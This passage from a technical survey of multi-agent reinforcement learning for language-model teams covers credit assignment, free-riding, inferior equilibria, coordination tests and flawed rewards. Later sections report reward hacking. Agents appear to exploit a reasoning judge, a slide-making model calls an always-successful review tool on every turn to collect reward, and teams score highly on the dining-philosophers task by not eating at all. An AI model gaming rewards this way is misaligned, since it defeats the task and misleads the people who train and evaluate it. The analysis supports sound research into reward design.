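Whether this favours short exchanges depends on how well the team is doing. Suppose a model can continue in two turns or six, with the same chance of success either way, and the group's mean reward is 0.5. If the exchange so far gives a 75% chance of success, the average advantage (without dividing by the standard deviation) is +0.25. The average pushes are then +0.125 for the short continuation and +0.042 for the long one, so training favours the short one. If the chance of success is only 25%, the pushes are −0.125 and −0.042, so training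 favours the long one. At the start of the exchange, where the chance of success equals the group's mean, both average pushes are zero.

The theorem also does not single out the reasoner, since the division applies equally to both agents' turns. Nor does a blank reply end an exchange, because only the planner can do that. A more plausible link is that the planner does the calculation itself and finishes at once, as in the "ELLIPSE" example. This makes the exchange as short as possible and leaves the reasoner nothing to do. Once the planner stops using the reasoner's replies, the team reward gives the reasoner no push on average, so it does not restore the reasoner's contribution.

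As evidence for their account, Zhang and colleagues report that exchanges with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than others during the first 20 training steps. Their account predicts this association, but easy problems could also produce it, since they need few turns and leave little for a second agent to add. If the 74.4% score does come from the single-turn version of ReMA, the division cannot explain it either, because dividing by one has no effect.

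### Dr. MAMR

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right (Dr. MAMR), changes ReMA in three ways. It removes the division by the number of turns, rewards messages that influence the next message, and rewards the reasoner for starting again at the right moment.

The influence reward uses a measure that takes less computation than the one described above. The training program computes the probability of the message that came next twice, once with the preceding message in the history and once without it. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the preceding message's influence is $\ln(0.6/0.2)=1.10$. A single continuation gives an unreliable estimate, and resampling many would take too much computation, so the program averages the influence of messages with nearly the same meaning across all the rollouts. To find these messages, it uses a small language model to turn each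 message into a vector, then groups messages whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues call this measure "Shapley-inspired", although it does not compare different combinations of agents as an exact Shapley value does. Their published formula subtracts the two log-probabilities in the opposite order, so as written it would give a negative score to a message that made the next one more likely, and training would discourage influence. This is presumably a notation error, because both agents' influence rose under Dr. MAMR.

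The more the agents talk, the more easily an early mistake by the reasoner causes errors in its later work. Dr. MAMR therefore lets the reasoner write a restart marker, discard its earlier replies and work again from the planner's instructions. The program then checks how hiding those replies changes the probability of the final answer. It gives the restart a reward of +1 if hiding them makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 in the opposite cases. The base model seldom restarts unprompted, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on conversations into which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart.

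The advantage of message $t$ in rollout $j$ combines the three signals:

$$A_{j,t}=\tilde A_{j,t}+0.1\,\tilde C_{j,t}+0.1\,\tilde R_{j,t}$$

Here $\tilde A$ is the usual advantage from the final answer, $\tilde C$ the influence and $\tilde R$ the restart reward, each after normalisation. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | One agent with GRPO | Untrained | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
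|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7B | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14B | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

Dr. MAMR beat a single trained agent at every model size, whereas ReMA never did. Dr. MAMR's training was also more stable than that of the 7-billion-parameter ReMA team, whose reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps. The exact size of the gain over ReMA is uncertain because Dr. MAMR was trained on a different set of problems from the one used for Wan and colleagues' published scores.

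Zhang and colleagues then removed one change at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Keeping the division by turns | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Without the influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| Without restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

Every removal lowered every score, and removing the influence reward caused the largest drop or tied for it. The AIME differences amount to one or two problems, so the OlympiadBench column is more informative. All of these figures are accuracies, so they show that the changes help the team solve problems, but not that removing the division makes the reasoner contribute more.

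In another test, Zhang and colleagues also scored each turn with a model trained to judge mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed within about 30 steps, which they attribute to the agents exploiting the judge. However, their formula adds the score to the probability ratio instead of the advantage. The score can change the gradient there only by triggering the clipping, so the collapse is weak evidence against scoring individual turns.

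### Influence is not the same as help

A message can change what a teammate writes next and make the result worse. The planner's faulty count in the "ELLIPSE" example probably had a lot of influence, since the reasoner repeated its result. Even an irrelevant message can change an answer, so *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) uses a control in which an agent receives a helper's message about a different question.

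The reverse also happens. If a reasoner confirms a correct plan, the planner may continue as it would have anyway, and the confirmation gets an influence score near zero. The final answer is the only message the scorer reads, but it gets no influence score because no message follows it.

In Dr. MAMR, the final answer's correctness normally outweighs influence, which has a weight of only 0.1. This changes when every rollout in a group fails, because the usual advantages are then zero and only the influence and restart terms remain. The influence term rewards messages that steer the teammate in any direction, including a wrong one.

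One way to reward help directly is to measure whether a message moves its reader towards the right answer. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) does this in a task where each agent sees part of a table of ratings and the team has to find the best option. The training program has the full table, so it can calculate how likely each option is to be best given the information an agent has, before and after a message arrives. A message receives little reward if it repeats ratings the reader already has, and a misleading message is not rewarded for influencing the reader. Few real tasks allow such an exact calculation.

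### Measurements in other trained teams

Removing an agent's messages and scoring the final answer comes closer to measuring its contribution. Li and colleagues did this with three pairs in which a first agent thinks and a second solves. Without the first agent's message, MATH500 scores fell from 77.6% to 76.0%, from 61.0% to 56.4%, and from 53.4% to 52.0%, a drop of between 7 and 23 problems out of 500. These pairs had been trained with a reward that credits the first agent for its own effect. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test on pairs trained with the shared reward, so the test cannot show whether sharing the reward causes free-riding.

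A removal test can make an agent look more useful than it is. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows that deleting a message shifts the distribution of what later agents read. A solver that has always received a plan may do badly without one partly because the situation is unfamiliar.

In the largest recent test of a shared advantage, every kind of agent showed plenty of activity. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all with the same weights and the same advantage. In software projects, one specialist often became a lead engineer. It made twice as many tool calls for production work as the others and used 6.5% of its calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. The other specialists increasingly tested and reviewed its code. If we judged contribution by who wrote the most,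 we would mistake much of this specialisation for free-riding.

The share of rollouts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate also rose during training, from 10% to nearly 60%. This doesn't show that the specialists contributed more, and Zarov and colleagues did not remove individual specialists to measure each one's contribution.

In their figures on team size, lines of code grew roughly as $N^{0.41}$, where $N$ is the number of specialists, so doubling the specialists produced only about a third more code. Free-riding could cause this, but so could a shortage of useful work. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification, which fits a shortage of work better. Growth also looks slower than it is because $N$ leaves out the chief executive.

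Zarov and colleagues observed free-riding when they gave the agents an individual incentive for it. They used a public-goods game, in which each player decides how much of its own money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. Average contributions peaked at 81% midway through training, fell to 31%, and recovered to about half by the end. In 71% of the games played by the later checkpoints, nobody contributed in the final round. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

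## How agents settle on an inferior joint habit

A team can earn less reward than it could even when every agent contributes and gets the right credit on average. The agents may have adapted to each other so closely that the reward would fall if any one of them changed alone, although it would rise if they changed together.

A joint policy is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can raise its own expected reward by changing only its own policy. When all agents share one reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because the shared reward is already at its maximum and no agent can raise it further. But other equilibria can exist, and some can be much worse.

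### Two interfaces for one program

Suppose models A and B each write half of the date-sorting program in parallel. Each chooses whether to exchange dates with the other half as date objects (interface X) or as plain text (interface Y). If both use X, the program passes every test and scores 1. If both use Y, it puts some dates in the wrong order and scores 0.6. If they choose differently, it crashes and scores 0.

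Both using X and both using Y are equilibria, since a model that switches alone causes a crash. If B picks X with probability $q$, A earns $q$ on average by picking X and $0.6(1-q)$ by picking Y. X is therefore the better choice for A only if

$$q>0.6(1-q),\quad\text{that is,}\quad q>0.375$$

The same threshold applies to B. Suppose habits from pretraining lead each model to pick X 30% of the time. Y then earns more, so both models shift towards it, which makes X even less rewarding.

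| Each model's chance of picking X | Average reward for X | Average reward for Y | Team's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.384 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.424 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.496 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.600 |

The team's reward rises throughout, so the training curve looks healthy. The models also discover that X works. At the start, both pick X in 9% of rollouts, so 53% of groups of eight contain at least one program that scores 1. But the crashes that X causes in the other rollouts outweigh these successes.

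The starting point decides the outcome, and if both models began at 50%, the same updates would lead them to X. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) measures how often learners reach each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead to it. It uses replicator dynamics, a model of learning in which an action's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the agent's average. In one two-action game, 26% of starting points lead to the less common equilibrium. By the same calculation, about 32% of starting points in the X and Y game lead to Y.

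### Why more accurate credit does not help

As with any shared advantage, these updates follow the correct gradient of the team's average reward. Changing the baseline cannot redirect them. Let $p$ be A's probability of picking X, and let a single weight $\theta$ control it through $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. For any baseline $b$ that does not depend on A's own choice, the expected update is proportional to

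$$p(1-p)\big[(q-b)-(0.6(1-q)-b)\big]=p(1-p)(1.6q-0.6)$$

The baseline cancels. With both models at 30%, the result is −0.025, so A moves towards Y.

This remains true with a counterfactual baseline, which takes B's choice into account. With B's choice fixed, A's average reward is 0.3 if B picked X and 0.42 if B picked Y. Choosing X therefore gives A an advantage of +0.7 when B picks X and −0.42 when B picks Y, which averages to −0.084 over B's choices. Subtracting the team's average reward of 0.384 gives the same −0.084. Y averages +0.036 with either baseline. The counterfactual baseline removes noise, which may make the inferior outcome more certain, because noisy updates occasionally move a team past the 37.5% threshold.

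GRPO's division by the standard deviation can change the direction of the update, though not always for the better. In a group of two attempts with unequal rewards, the better attempt gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap. The group moves A towards X or Y only if A picked X in one attempt and Y in the other. The X attempt scores higher if B also picked X in it, which has probability $q$. The Y attempt scores higher if B picked Y both times, which has probability $(1-q)^2$. These probabilities are equal at $q=38.2\%$, slightly above the correct threshold.

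This threshold would stay the same if the team scored only 0.1 when both agents used Y. The correct threshold would then be 9%, so a team starting at 30% should learn X, but GRPO with groups of two would still lead it to Y. Larger groups reduce this distortion, and MAGRPO avoids it by leaving out the division.

### The climbing game and relative overgeneralisation

Claus and Boutilier studied this problem in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), using small games and Q-learning agents that increasingly pick the action with the highest estimated reward. In their climbing game, two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same reward. The last row and column here give each action's average reward against a teammate that chooses at random.

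| | Agent 2 picks a | Agent 2 picks b | Agent 2 picks c | Agent 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Agent 1 picks b | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| Agent 1 picks c | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Agent 2's average | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The best outcome is 11, when both pick a. Early in training, however, the agents choose almost at random, so c looks best to both and they settle on it for a reward of 5. Agent 2 then discovers that b earns 6 while its teammate picks c, and switches. Agent 1 now finds that b earns 7 and follows. Neither can gain by changing alone, so they stay there. Picking a would become worthwhile only if an agent expected its teammate to pick a at least 47% of the time and b otherwise.

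This failure is called *relative overgeneralisation*. Agents judge each action by its average result across a teammate's choices, many of them poor, so they prefer an action that works tolerably whatever the teammate does to one that works very well only when the teammate picks the right match. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) shows that this can occur without penalties. In its example, the team gets 10 if both agents pick *a* and 0 if only one does, while any combination of *b* and *c* earns between 5 and 7. With a teammate who chooses at random, *a* averages 3.3, *b* 3.7 and *c* 4.3, so both agents tend to settle on *c*, for a reward of 7.

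Wei and Luke say the problem needs at least three actions per agent. This is true if the agents share one reward and start by choosing evenly at random. Under those conditions, two agents with two actions each cannot both prefer the inferior equilibrium's action, because adding their comparisons of average reward would cancel the rewards for mismatched actions and imply that the inferior outcome was worth more than the best one. The X and Y game has the problem with only two actions because its agents start with a preference for Y.

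Claus and Boutilier's penalty game adds a second difficulty. Two matching pairs of risky actions earn 10, a safe pair earns 2, and two mismatches incur a penalty. Against a random teammate, the safe action has a higher expected reward when the penalty is worse than −8. In their experiments, agents reached one of the best outcomes less often as the penalty grew. Agents that could observe each other's actions still had this problem, because they weighted each outcome by how likely they thought their teammate was to take the action leading to it.

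Policy gradients have the same weakness. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows mathematically how relative overgeneralisation keeps them from coordinating better in cooperative games with continuous actions. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, tested MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, on the climbing game. It earned 175 over 25 rounds (7 per round), out of a possible 275. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also found that MAPPO missed the best outcome in this game.

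In the penalty game with a penalty of −100, MAPPO settled on the safe pair in Zhao and colleagues' runs but reached one of the best outcomes in Christianos and colleagues' runs. The two papers used different training setups, which could matter in a game where early random choices decide the result.

### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Claus and Boutilier proved that their learners reach an equilibrium if exploration and the learning rate decrease suitably over time. The proof does not establish which equilibrium they reach, and Claus and Boutilier warn that convergence can be very slow in complicated games.

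Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved a similar result for policy gradients. In a Markov potential game, a single function, the potential, tracks how much any agent gains by changing its own policy. When all agents share a reward, the potential is the expected team reward. They showed that if all agents follow their own gradients at the same time, they reach a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing alone. With exact gradients, the number of updates needed grows at most in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$. With gradients estimated from samples and some random exploration, the bound is proportional to $1/\epsilon^6$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by 64.

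*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that another gradient method eventually converges to an equilibrium. Both results are consistent with a team settling on Y. Leonardos and colleagues point out that different equilibria can have different values.

The theorem also assumes that every agent observes the full state and that each action's probability can be adjusted separately. Language models meet neither condition, because each model sees only part of the state and changing one weight affects the probabilities of many outputs. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a team trained with GRPO will reach even an inferior equilibrium.

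### Splitting the reward can create a worse equilibrium

The inferior equilibrium exists from the start in the X and Y game, but a designer can also create one by dividing the team's reward badly. The appendix to Liu and colleagues' MAGRPO paper gives two ways to divide the reward in their game with outcomes of 10, 7 and 0. Each pair in the last two columns gives the rewards of agents 1 and 2.

| Choices of agents 1 and 2 | Team reward | First split | Second split |
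|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 3, 4 | 1, 6 |
| 2 and 1 | 7 | 4, 3 | 6, 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first split keeps the outcome worth 10 stable, because an agent that switches to option 2 alone gets 4 instead of 5. The second is the careless split from the opening section, which makes the outcomes worth 7 stable. In general, the best outcome in this game is stable as long as the agent that picks option 2 alone gets no more than 5 of the 7.

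The second split has a third equilibrium, in which each agent picks each option half the time. Each agent then earns 3 on average, so the team averages 6, less than in either of the other two equilibria.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, observed this kind of drift in language models trained on individual rewards. The models tended to cooperate at first, but standard reinforcement learning made them opportunistic in games where individual and collective interests conflict. Piche and colleagues countered this with an algorithm that accounts for the other agents' learning.

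Leaving the reward undivided avoids this danger, but it does not guarantee that training will find the best joint policy.

### Judging actions by their best results

One remedy is to ignore some of the low rewards that a teammate's mistakes cause early in training. Wei and Luke's *lenient learning* starts by judging an action mainly by its highest rewards and gradually shifts to its average reward. In their three-action example, the highest rewards are 10 for a, 6 for b and 7 for c, so a lenient agent starts by favouring a. When rewards are random, the shift to averages keeps the agent from continuing to favour an action that once earned a high reward by chance.

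Zhao and colleagues adapted this idea to policy gradients by setting negative advantages to zero, so training makes successful actions more likely but never directly penalises unsuccessful ones. Their method, OptiMAPPO, earned the full 275 in the climbing game and 250 in every penalty game, while MAPPO earned 50 in the games with penalties of −25 or worse. Across 19 tasks with simulated robots and a cooperative cooking game, OptiMAPPO beat strong alternatives on 13 and matched them on the rest. It learned more slowly at first on the robot tasks because it discards the information in negative advantages.

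In the X and Y game, clipping would lead the team that starts with a 30% probability of X to settle on X. The baseline is the average reward, 0.384. When A picks X, the team succeeds in 30% of rollouts with an advantage of 0.616, for an average of 0.185. When A picks Y, the team succeeds in 70% of rollouts with an advantage of 0.216, for a lower average of 0.151. If both models start with the same probability of X, clipping lowers the threshold for settling on X from 37.5% to 25%, so a team that starts at 20% would still settle on Y.

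Clipping only helps if it is applied to individual rollouts. If a program first averaged over B's choices, which assigns credit more precisely, X would have an advantage of −0.084 and Y one of +0.036. Clipping would then set X's advantage to zero and leave Y's unchanged, so training would still favour Y and the remedy would fail.

Optimism can also mislead when rewards are unreliable, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If a program sometimes passes a flaky test by luck, the update reinforces the pass and ignores the failures. Neither they nor Wei and Luke tested their methods on language models, whose scores often come from incomplete tests or another model's judgement.

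Pareto Actor-Critic, from Christianos and colleagues, is even more optimistic because it evaluates each action as if the teammates will respond with the best match. In the X and Y game, it would value X at 1 and Y at 0.6 whatever the teammate currently did, so it would favour X from any starting point. It was the only method they tested that reached a best equilibrium in all three of their matrix games: the penalty game, the two-agent climbing game and the three-agent climbing game.

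The method finds the best match using a critic that compares the teammates' possible actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Christianos and colleagues also tested an approximation that considers agents in pairs, but it settled on an inferior outcome in the three-agent climbing game. With language models, even a single teammate could write far too many different programs to compare them all.

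### Talking before acting

Agents could also agree on an action before committing to it. Researchers have tried this remedy with language models, mostly by prompting them rather than training them together. The experiments often use the stag hunt, in which hunting a stag brings the highest reward but only works if everyone joins in, while hunting a hare is safer. In Christianos and colleagues' two-player version, each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If they differ, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. With a partner who chooses at random, hunting the stag earns 2 on average and hunting hares earns 2.5.

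Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four language models play a stag hunt. When the four models came from different developers, cooperation rose from 0% without communication to 96.7% when each could send a single word beforehand. In groups of two pairs of related models, it rose from 52.2% to 100%.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a broader test with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs played ten rounds of one of four games, with or without exchanging a non-binding sentence before each round. Players switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages also raised average payoffs in all four games. But the effect varied a lot between models. Messages made Falcon 3 barely steadier in the stag hunt,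 and they made play less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and description.

Communication can also lower payoffs when agents' interests conflict. In Madmoun and Lahlou's public-goods game with punishment, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184 to 128. Other agents exploited and punished those that signalled their willingness to cooperate. When the researchers made contributions more valuable, messages raised both contributions and payoffs. A team with a single shared reward does not have this conflict, so the stag-hunt results are more relevant to it. Those results don't show whether models would learn to use messages well during GRPO training.

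In the coding example, letting B read A's half before writing its own would be enough to avoid the inferior habit. When A's half uses X, B earns 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise, so training always pushes B towards X. Likewise, training pushes B towards Y when A's half uses Y. Once B matches reliably, A earns 1 for X and 0.6 for Y, so the correct gradient favours X. This works as long as A picks X often enough for B to learn to match it. Generation is slower, because B has to wait for A.

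### Agreeing on a convention

If a designer already knows that X is better, telling the models to use it may be the simplest remedy. The instruction only has to raise each model's initial chance of picking X above 37.5%, because training then moves the models toward X.

A convention also helps when several choices are equally good. In the penalty game, two agents may aim for different best outcomes and so pick mismatched actions. Christianos and colleagues saw this with Friends Q-learning, another method that assumes teammates will choose the best matching action. Its agents sometimes mismatched and incurred the penalty of −100.

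Joint training can create such a convention, but only for the agents that trained together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with ten levers. Two agents earn a reward only if they pull the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together learn to pull an arbitrary one of the nine. If two agents from separate training runs each learned one of the nine at random, they would match only one time in nine. Without shared labels for the levers, they would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

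An outcome that is inferior for a team trained together can therefore be the best choice for agents meeting for the first time. Treutlein and colleagues prove that adding an agreed tie-breaking rule solves their formal version of the problem, but they consider agreeing on a rule contrary to the purpose of coordinating without prior agreement. They tested the rule only in two toy games.

Some evidence suggests that training language models produces consistent conventions. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), fine-tuned models tended to settle on one equilibrium in games that require coordination, and players from different stages of fine-tuning could still work together. This consistency doesn't show that the models settled on the best convention, because a team that always uses an inferior one is also consistent.

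### Exploring more widely

More random exploration would help in the X and Y game. If each model picked an interface at random in a fraction $e$ of rollouts and otherwise followed its 30% habit, its chance of picking X would be $0.3+0.2e$. This exceeds the 37.5% threshold when $e$ is also above 37.5%.

In the climbing game, the same remedy makes the problem worse, because a teammate's random choices make the best action look bad. Zhao and colleagues tested two general exploration methods on this game, one that adds noise to the advantages and one that lets the agents coordinate their exploration through a shared hidden variable. Both scored 175, no more than MAPPO, and both settled on the safe pair in the games with penalties of −25 or worse. A third method, which steers agents towards rarely visited situations, solved a box-pushing task with a penalty for pushing alone, but it relies on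 a table of states that soon becomes too large in bigger problems.

Claus and Boutilier had more success by directing exploration towards actions with a high best-case reward. In the penalty game, using best-case reward alone did badly because the agents aimed for different best outcomes. Weighting the best-case reward by how likely the teammate was to make the matching choice led to a best outcome every time. Mixing best-case and average reward also led to a best outcome every time, and gave the agents more reward during learning.

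It is also harder to tell whether agents are exploring when they are language models. *Maestro* (2025), which proposes a training method for teams of language models, notes that the models' outputs can look diverse but mean much the same thing. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, might produce a hundred differently worded functions from model A that all pass dates as text and so never test interface X.

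## Telling coordination from a high team score

Agents coordinate when each one chooses its actions based on what its teammates do, or what it can expect them to do, and the team does better as a result. In the date-sorting program, model B coordinates with model A if B's code accepts text because A's function returns text, and would have accepted date objects if A's function had returned those. The team reward does not measure coordination directly. It can be high because one agent did all the work, or because the scorer rewards something easier than the task.

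Agents can also agree without coordinating. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 20 too high and all ten agents lower their guesses by 20, it ends up 180 too low, so the agents have to respond differently from one another.

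Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. To look for coordination, Riedl tested whether the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error better than they did after shuffling, which breaks the links between agents. Only groups with the third prompt showed a clear effect, although success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

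### Replacing a partner and removing the messages

One way to test what a team has learned is to give one of its agents a new partner. As an easy version of this test, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) recommends training several teams with the same method but different random seeds, then mixing their members. The score with the original partner is called *self-play*, and the score with a partner from another run is called *cross-play*.

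Self-play and cross-play scores can differ greatly. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on the cooking game Overcooked V2. On one layout, pairs trained with standard reinforcement learning averaged 154 points in self-play and −55 in cross-play. The paper also reports results for game-playing programs that language models wrote and tested only in self-play during development. On the same layout, programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 138 in self-play and 137 in cross-play.

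A large drop may mean only that the original pair coordinated through a convention that strangers don't share. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem in a game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. The team scores 10 for a correct guess and −10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light at no penalty, or let Bob see the animal for a penalty of 5. "On means cat" and "on means dog" both score 10 if the players agree. If strangers are equally likely to hold either convention, signalling scores 0 on average, while showing Bob the animal guarantees 5. Gemini 3 Pro always used the light to mean "cat", which worked with its own copies but poorly with other models.

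A score that doesn't drop with a new partner is also ambiguous. The agent may adapt well to new partners, or it may not depend on its partner at all. Pairing it with a partner that does nothing helps distinguish these cases, because an agent that was working alone will score as well as before. Replacement partners can also be too similar to the originals, so *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) mixes agents from different implementations of a method as well as from different seeds.

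Another check is to remove the agents' messages. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this on 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents work in separate copies of the same code, each adding a different feature. A script then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features.

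Letting agents message each other significantly reduced conflicting edits for most models but did not significantly raise any model's success rate. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines. Pairs that began with a plan had merge conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others. But code that merges cleanly can still fail. In one case, the agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

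A researcher who measures both conflict avoidance and completion of the joint task can use the message test to tell them apart. An influence score is not enough for this, because it shows only that a message changed what a teammate did.

### A high reward without a meal

Hasan and BusiReddyGari found an extreme mismatch between reward and results in the dining philosophers problem, a standard computer science problem that Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on the same side, they reach a *deadlock*, in which each holds one fork and waits for another that a neighbour won't release.

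In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), copies of one model play all the philosophers. On its turn, a philosopher can pick up or put down either fork, eat, or wait. The prompt sets the goal of eating as many meals as possible and includes a warning about deadlock. A meal takes at least three turns (two to pick up the forks and one to eat), so each philosopher can eat at most once in an episode of five rounds. The study runs 30 episodes for each of seven model conditions at tables of 5, 10 and 15 philosophers, for a total of 630.

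After each episode, a program calculates a reward from four parts:

$$R=S+w_M M-w_U U-w_P P$$

$S$ is 1 if the team avoids deadlock and 0 otherwise. $M$ measures the meals eaten, $U$ measures how unevenly the philosophers share them, and $P$ is a further penalty that an inactive team doesn't incur. The weight on $S$ is 1, and the other weights are at most 0.5. The models are never shown this formula. The table gives their average rewards.

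| Model | 5 philosophers | 10 philosophers | 15 philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.827 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.848 | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.866 | 0.861 | 0.926 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 0.837 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.454 | 0.673 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.128 | 0.350 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3-14B after GRPO | 0.092 | 0.255 | 0.287 |

Mistral-Small scored 0.827 at the table of five without eating any meals. It avoided deadlock in 25 of 30 episodes, for an average of 0.833, and the last penalty reduced that by 0.006.

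A team that does nothing scores even higher. If nobody picks up a fork, there is no deadlock, so $S=1$. There are no meals, so $M=0$. Everyone has eaten equally little, so $U=0$, and with no actions $P=0$ as well. The reward is

$$R=1+0-0-0=1$$

This happened in a smaller experiment by Hasan and BusiReddyGari. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 produced no valid actions and scored 1.0 in all nine configurations.

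A team can lower its score by starting to eat. A team that avoids deadlock scores higher than an idle one only if its bonus for meals is larger than its two penalties combined. For all four commercial models, the penalty for uneven meals was by itself larger than the bonus.

Better credit assignment would not solve this problem, because the reward itself ranks doing nothing above much useful work, so an accurate gradient can lead the team towards inaction. The game with interfaces X and Y was different, because its reward ranked the outcomes correctly but training could still lead the team to the worse one. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest giving the bonus for avoiding deadlock only if someone has eaten. This would remove the reward for complete inaction, but a team could still get the bonus after a single meal. MAGRPO's cooperation bonus has a similar weakness, since a program has to pass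 only one test to earn it.

### Other rewards that pay for inaction

Models can learn to exploit such loopholes during training. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO to make slides using a set of tools. The tool for reviewing slides always reported success, even when there were no slides, so each call earned a reward of 0.01. At one checkpoint, the model called this tool on all 35 turns, made no slides and received a total reward of 0.35.

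Penalties for mistakes can have a similar effect. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $\lambda$, and declining to answer earns 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer if

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 3, for example, a model should answer when it is more than 75% sure. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) shows that policy-gradient training may not teach a model this rule. The model can drift towards declining every question, and a penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't reliably prevent this.

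In an older example, *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) varied the collision penalty in simulated crowds and found that very large penalties made agents reach their destinations less often. The largest penalty also led to the lowest energy use, so measuring energy alone would have made those agents look the most efficient.

### What one GRPO run can establish

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on the dining philosophers reward, with five philosophers. Each of the 16 training steps used two groups of three rollouts, for 96 episodes in total. The training reward peaked at step nine, but they evaluated the model from the final step.

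At the table of five, the average reward fell from 0.128 before training to 0.092 after. Deadlocks rose from about 87% to 90% of episodes, or one more episode in 30, and the meal rate fell from 0.020 to 0.008. The difference in reward has a p-value of 0.66, so a gap at least this large would be common even if training had no effect. The implied 95% confidence interval for the change is roughly −0.20 to +0.13. The upper end would double the original reward, so the result does not rule out a substantial improvement.

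The training setup also gave GRPO little to learn from. If each rollout has an 87% chance of deadlock, about 65% of groups of three contain only deadlocks. In those groups, small differences in the other parts of the reward determine the advantages. With GRPO's usual scaling, rewards of 0, 0 and −0.01 give advantages of 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. In a group with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, each deadlock gets an advantage of −0.71, so the −0.01 rollout is pushed down twice as hard.

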